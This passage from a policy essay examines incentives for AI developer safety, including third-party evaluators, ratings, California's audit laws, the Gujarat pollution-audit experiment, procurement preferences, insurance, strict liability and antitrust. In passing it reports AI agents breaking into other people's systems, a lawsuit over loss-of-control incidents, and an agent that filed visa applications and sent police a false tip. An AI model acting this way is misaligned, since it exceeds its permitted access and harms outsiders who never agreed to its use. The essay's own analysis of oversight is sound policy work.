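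The government added to the pressure. OpenAI signed the White House accord at the end of September and later presented its evaluator programme as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the company did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. He thought the programme might well satisfy the accord, which suggests that OpenAI may have built it to meet that weaker commitment.

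Liability could explain some of the timing. In the week of the announcement, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI could not have negotiated agreements with four organisations in a few days, so the lawsuit did not prompt the programme. But the company may have expected legal trouble since July, and outside assessors would help it show that it had taken reasonable care. They could also produce evidence against it, which gives its lawyers a reason to limit their access.

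Buyers probably played a smaller part. OpenAI's newest model was selling well despite the incidents, so customers were not obviously forcing the company to act. Much of the evaluators' work also concerns whether a model could secretly work against its developer, which few customers could judge themselves. A large bank might still ask for an outside assessment before giving an agent access to its systems. Evidence of buyer pressure would be much stronger if several contracts requiring such assessments turned out to predate September.

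Comparing developers would help to separate the other motives:

- If Google and Meta, which also signed the accord, soon give evaluators similar access without a scandal of their own, the accord is a likely cause.
- If only developers whose agents broke into other people's systems do so, the incidents and the resulting legal risk explain more.
- If OpenAI widens access after the lawsuit ends and attention has moved on, its executives' beliefs or its staff deserve more of the credit.

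### Did the leaders pull their rivals up?

In Amodei's account of the race to the top, customers play a minor role. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says something similar "sometimes" happens with customers or the media.

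This mechanism is plausible because frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, and losing one hurts a company more than losing an ordinary customer. But Amodei is describing his own company's success and doesn't say how many practices have spread this way. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about its importance.

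The history of safety frameworks offers some support for Amodei. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which compete with Anthropic for the same researchers, published theirs long before Meta did. But both also had other reasons to publish them. In July 2023 they and Anthropic made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the British government was preparing the first international AI safety summit for that November. Companies facing the same pressure can adopt similar policies one after another without the first causing the rest.

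The two explanations predict different patterns. If companies adopt a practice to keep up with a leader, it should spread first to the leader's closest competitors, and their versions should resemble the leader's. If all of them are reacting to shared pressure, they should adopt it at about the same time, around a deadline, an accident or a threatened law, and so should companies that barely compete with the leader.

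Anthropic provided a model for safety frameworks and embedded evaluators, and its closest rivals copied at least the outline. Slower companies adopted frameworks when the deadline arrived for a promise they had made to governments, and OpenAI brought in embedded evaluators after a summer of accidents and an agreement with the president. Anthropic's example seems to explain the form of these practices better than their timing.

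Competition also weakened safety in the clearest case of a safety practice becoming a burden. OpenAI based its 2025 clause on what a rival might release, and Anthropic made its willingness to pause depend on its lead over rivals. Amodei now argues that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can raise.

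## Ways to make a safety reputation worth more

Legislators or large buyers who want more safety than developers have maintained voluntarily can make a developer's safety easier to see, increase the reward for it, or get rivals to match it sooner.

### Ratings that compare developers

A bank that reads three developers' system cards won't know which model is least likely to leak the bank's files, because each developer chose its own tests. A rating would help if one outside body ran the same tests on every developer's models and made the tests harder as scores rose, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) does for cars.

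Crash ratings are the best evidence that market rewards can push companies above the legal minimum for safety, but they did little for pedestrians until Euro NCAP counted pedestrian protection towards the overall star rating. An AI rating scheme could likewise withhold its top grade from any model that does badly on the safety of people other than its user, however reliable it is for the user.

Public ratings may also influence regulators. In 2017 the Indian state of Maharashtra began publishing star ratings for large factories, based on government tests of their particle emissions. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by a network of economists who run randomised trials, reports pilot results suggesting that a public rating makes the regulator more likely to take legal action against a factory. It doesn't report whether emissions fell. The full trial,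 described in IGC's *Clearing the air*, shows some ratings only to the factory and others to the public, so it can separate the effect of public pressure from the effect of a factory learning its own rating.

California nearly created an official standard for AI safety above the legal minimum. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the June version of the bill contained one standard for compliance with state law and another for AI systems that "substantially" exceed it. The final law has neither, so California will approve assessors without defining what counts as a safer model.

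One sign that an AI safety rating is failing would be nearly every developer getting a top score, as with San Diego's restaurant grades. Another would be scores rising while outsiders still find as many leaks and break-ins as before.

### California's two laws on auditors

An audit checks whether the developer's account of its own safety is true. SB 813 and AB 1405 both became law on 9 September 2026.

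GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must say which benchmarks and methods they would use. An approved organisation may charge a market-rate fee to the developer it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

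The law does not require developers to hire an auditor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the senator who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer that volunteers gets a small legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from its model, an audit to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. An early version of the bill offered a much larger benefit, according to the law firm Pillsbury, by giving certified developers a defence against some civil claims. The final version gives developers less reason to volunteer, but a mistaken audit cannot by itself defeat a victim's claim.

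CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the second law. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that a developer needs to comply with state law. They must follow rules on independence:

- An auditor cannot have a financial or employment interest in the developer that would be likely to impair its judgement.
- It cannot audit its own work.
- Its staff cannot negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit, or audit work for which they were responsible there in the previous 12 months.

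The auditor's report must describe any shortcomings and any information the auditor could not get. The report goes to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. Illinois, by contrast, will make large developers publish a summary of their audits.

Both Californian laws still let the developer choose and pay its auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

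### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem with pollution audits. From 1996, highly polluting plants had to hire a certified auditor every year. Auditors could work at the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the state could decertify any that filed false reports. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000. Some auditors probably never took the measurements.

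Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants, and they changed four things for a randomly chosen half:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
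3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard. Many of these readings fell just inside the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

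Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think the plants cleaned up because they knew the regulator would now receive accurate reports. The regulator punished the worst offenders most severely and could cut off their electricity. The experiment therefore doesn't show that honest audits would reduce pollution if nobody acted on them. It also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all of them together. J-PAL reports that Gujarat made random assignment compulsory statewide in 2015.

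AB 1405's rules resemble Gujarat's original safeguards more than they resemble the reform. In an AI version of the reform, developers would pay into a pool, and an agency would assign a qualified evaluator and pay them from it. A second evaluator would repeat a sample of the tests unannounced. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes Anthropic's proposal for part of this, government or pooled funding that would keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer.

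Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to choose from, whereas business groups that opposed AB 1405 called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". Pollution is also easier to check, because two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. Competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model would help a terrorist, so a bonus for matching a second evaluator's result might only teach evaluators to agree. If the audits were failing, repeat tests would keep revealing faults that the first auditor missed, or results would cluster just inside the pass mark, as they did in Gujarat.

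### Tax credits and government purchasing

An honest audit earns a developer nothing if its customers don't care about the result. In *Catalytic Regulation*, law professor Arbel (2026) proposes that governments provide the missing reward through incentives for safety rather than penalties for carelessness. The incentives include tax credits for safety research, tax credits for customers who buy certified models, priority in federal purchasing, and a presidential medal. Arbel argues that Congress is more likely to accept rewards than mandates.

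He models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave rich drug companies a reason to spend additional money on rare diseases. He thinks AI developers have a similar allocation problem. He writes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and later gave it 1% to 2%.

Arbel's main worry about the research credit is that safety work can be hard to tell apart from work that makes a model more capable. He relies on audits to separate them, and thinks no company would build an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy. But a company could simply relabel reliability work it was going to do anyway, and taxpayers would get nothing new. If claimed safety spending rose but results on outside tests did not improve, that would be a sign of relabeling.

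A government can also reward safety when it buys AI for its own use. Suppose a state wants a model for 100,000 employees. An ordinary model costs $30 per employee per month, including a normal profit, and better safeguards against misuse add $3 to that. The state gives a price preference to any model whose safeguards an independent auditor has verified. It deducts a percentage from that model's price when comparing bids, but pays the full price if the model wins.

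To win at $33, the safer model needs a preference of at least 9.1% (1 − 30/33). The price must also include the reputation premium, which for a patient developer is $0.30 if audits reveal cheating after one period and $0.99 if they take three. These premiums raise the required preference to 9.9% and 11.7% respectively, so a 10% preference would be enough only with the faster audits.

These figures assume that only the state's copies have the safeguards, which would not protect anyone from the developer's other customers. If every copy has them and nobody else will pay, the state has to cover the whole cost. Leaving out the reputation premium, the preference depends on how much of the developer's business comes from buyers that use the rule:

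| Share of sales under the purchasing rule | Extra charge on each of those sales | Winning price | Preference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3 | $33 | 9.1% |
| 50% | $6 | $36 | 16.7% |
| 25% | $12 | $42 | 28.6% |
| 10% | $30 | $60 | 50% |

If buyers using the rule made up 10% of the market, the state would pay an extra $36 million a year for its 100,000 employees, compared with $3.6 million if every buyer used it. If the other customers each valued the safeguards at $2 a month and paid that much, the state's extra charge would drop from $30 to $12 per employee per month. A purchasing rule costs a government much less when many governments share it, or when the safeguards are also useful to ordinary customers.

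Arbel's credit for customers spreads the reward more widely. He suggests a tax credit, for example 10%, on each token, the unit of text that developers charge for. In the example with quick audits, a 10% credit would cut the safer model's price from $33.30 to $29.97, just below the ordinary model's price. The government would pay $3.33 for every user in the country who chose the safer model.

The evidence for these rewards is thin. Arbel points out that foreign manufacturers redesigned appliances to qualify for American energy-efficiency credits, but efficient appliances also save their owners money. He also cites a federal scheme that recognises safe workplaces. Its members have injury rates about half their industries' averages, but safer workplaces may be more likely to join.

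He uses the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic to show how much federal purchasing matters, but the Pentagon used its buying power there against limits that protected outsiders. Officials would find it harder to use a purchasing rule against such limits if the rule were written into law. The rule would still be failing if agencies regularly waived it or if verification almost never changed which bid won.

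### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance could help where customers have least reason to pay for safety, because the insurer bears the cost of harm to strangers. But a developer with full cover loses little from an accident and may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) examines when insurers prevent enough harm to outweigh this effect, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research but has an interest in the answer.

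Insurers can reduce risk only if firms would otherwise take too little care. Trout finds the most room for improvement in catastrophes that hurt people other than customers. For small accidents and faulty products, customers and courts already push firms to be careful.

The insurer then has to use its power, for example by inspecting the developer, refusing cover without certain safeguards, leaving the developer to pay part of any loss, or charging careful developers less. If it does none of this, it only prices the risk and spreads the cost. Trout lists cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

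For example, a developer with assets of $10 billion might have a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve that chance and prevent $250 million of expected harm. Without insurance, the developer would save only $50 million by adopting it, because the developer cannot lose more than it owns. With full cover and a premium that matched its risk, the developer would save $250 million in premiums, more than the safeguard costs. With full cover at a fixed premium, it would save nothing.

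Trout doubts that the market alone will produce good catastrophe insurance, and proposes a law requiring the few largest developers to buy cover for disasters that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally they would buy it from a single specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. They would not be allowed to use a "pure captive", an insurer that a company sets up to insure only itself. Like the mutual that nuclear companies own, this one would give each developer a reason to want careless rivals to improve.

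Nobody has the accident records to price the risk of an AI catastrophe accurately, so the first premiums would be partly guesswork. Insurance would not be working if careful and careless developers paid similar premiums, or if policies excluded the disasters that matter most.

### Strict liability

Insurers face less risk if victims rarely win in court. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must show what a careful developer would have done differently, but the developer holds most of the evidence. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took reasonable care. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this with laws in many places that make tiger owners pay for any injury their animals cause, however careful the owners were. The developer then gains from every precaution that prevents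 harm, including those no court would have thought to require.

Kahn linked the growing interest in strict liability to a run of incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The governments involved learned of these incidents only months after they happened, and Anthropic itself seems to have discovered them by rereading old logs. Such delays matter because liability rules can't deter failures that stay hidden. The White House responded by ordering frontier developers to disclose any known incidents and help those affected, which could make it easier for victims to bring claims.

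Kahn also reported objections that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source AI, and could push AI companies into their customers' markets. The first objection is strongest for a disaster that costs more than the developer owns, which is why liability and compulsory insurance work well together. The second arises because someone who publishes a model for anyone to download cannot supervise its use or take it back, so few would publish one if they had to pay for whatever strangers did with it. That may be the right result for a model that could help to build a weapon, but for most models it would be a real loss.

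The third objection is plausible because a developer that must pay for a hospital's mistakes may prefer to sell its own medical product and control how people use it. Contracts that make the hospital repay the developer for harm the hospital caused would weaken that motive. But if contracts passed all the liability to small customers with little money, the developer would have less reason to be careful and some victims would get nothing. Many known incidents but few payments to victims would suggest that this was happening.

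### Raising the minimum on a schedule

A law could also set how long a developer profits from a new safeguard before its rivals have to match it. Nothing ensures that the market alone would make this period the right length. For example, every two years a regulator could list the leading developers' safety practices, check which ones prevent harm, and require all developers to adopt those.

If a safeguard costs $15 million to develop and earns the leader $10 million a year until rivals match it, the leader would end up $5 million short after a one-year delay and $5 million ahead after a two-year delay. But the developer of a safeguard that earns nothing from customers would want the shortest possible delay, so that rivals had to bear the same cost.

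Japan has used a similar method for energy efficiency since the late 1990s. It sets targets for appliances and cars based on the most efficient models on sale and gives manufacturers several years to reach them. Efficiency is easier to measure than AI safety, and it saves customers money. The process can be slow without a timetable. Ten years after the American braking pledge, the rule that followed it is still not in force.

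SB 813 includes a weak version of the idea. It requires the agency to regularly review its criteria and update them as best practice changes, but those criteria apply to auditors, not models.

Scheduled increases in the legal minimum can stall if no developer exceeds it, because the regulator then has no better practice to copy. Leading developers might also stop innovating shortly before each review, or promote a practice that is cheap for them and expensive for everyone else. The schedule would have stopped working if each new minimum required only what every developer already did.

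### Whether these schemes protect large developers

Audits, certificates and insurance cost a small company more per sale than a large one. Large developers can also influence the rules. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, and Leland's work on industries that set their own standards gives a reason to expect these groups to set standards too high for newcomers. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law that makes audits compulsory. Their support could reflect concern for safety, a wish to burden smaller rivals, or both.

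It would be better for developers to share testing costs in proportion to revenue than to exempt small developers, whose models could still hurt strangers. Suppose five developers face the same tests, which cost $30 million per developer. Four have $20 billion of revenue each and one has $500 million. If all five paid into a $150 million pool in proportion to revenue, each large developer would pay about $37 million and the small one would pay about $0.9 million, or 3% of the cost of its tests.

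A trusted certificate can also help a new developer by shortening the period of losses that Shapiro's model predicts for a firm without a reputation. To check whether a certification scheme was protecting incumbents, regulators could track how many new developers obtain certificates and how long they wait.

### What competitors may agree on

Developers could do some of this themselves by agreeing on common standards, but they worry about American antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Courts would probably allow shared tests and incident reports. An agreement to pause development is riskier because it looks like competitors limiting what they produce.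 Felstead argues that even a small risk of prosecution may deter companies. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale, possibly for this reason.

He suggests that Congress could amend an existing law on joint research, which ensures that courts weigh the benefits of qualifying projects but excludes agreements to limit output. The amendment would allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and remain open to review. Congress could also copy the exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats. Without new legislation, the antitrust agencies could replace the collaboration guidelines they withdrew in December 2024, or developers could ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance.

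Any exemption should be narrow, because competitors can also agree not to exceed the legal minimum. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A similar agreement between AI developers could look like a safety standard while removing any reason to do more. An exemption could cover agreements on testing methods and minimum safety measures, but never limits on how much a developer does. A legal minimum needs no exemption, because developers that obey a law are not making an agreement with each other.

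### Which kind of safety each instrument helps

| Instrument | Problem it addresses | Buyer-facing safety | Third-party safety | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable ratings | Buyers cannot compare developers | Strong, if the tests resemble real use | Weak, unless it counts towards the overall grade | Nearly everyone gets the top grade |
| Independent audits | Nobody can check developers' claims | Useful to buyers who see the report | Strong only if a regulator acts on bad reports | Repeat tests find faults that the first audit missed |
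| Government purchasing | Too few buyers pay for extra safety | Useful, though many buyers would pay anyway | Useful, if many governments share one standard | Verification almost never changes who wins |
| Tax credits | Extra safety costs more than it earns | May pay for work that firms would do anyway | Useful, if the credit covers only this work | Claimed spending rises but outside tests do not improve |
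| Insurance | Developers can ignore harm they could never pay for | Small, because customers already demand care | Strong, if premiums follow each developer's risk | Careful and careless developers pay similar premiums |
| Strict liability | Victims outside the sale cannot make developers pay | Some, though contracts can shift the cost | Strong, if victims can trace the harm and the developer can pay | Many known incidents but few payments |
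| Scheduled rises in the minimum | Rivals do not match the leader | Good, if the leader profits before rivals catch up | Strong, because every developer bears the cost | Each new minimum only describes common practice |
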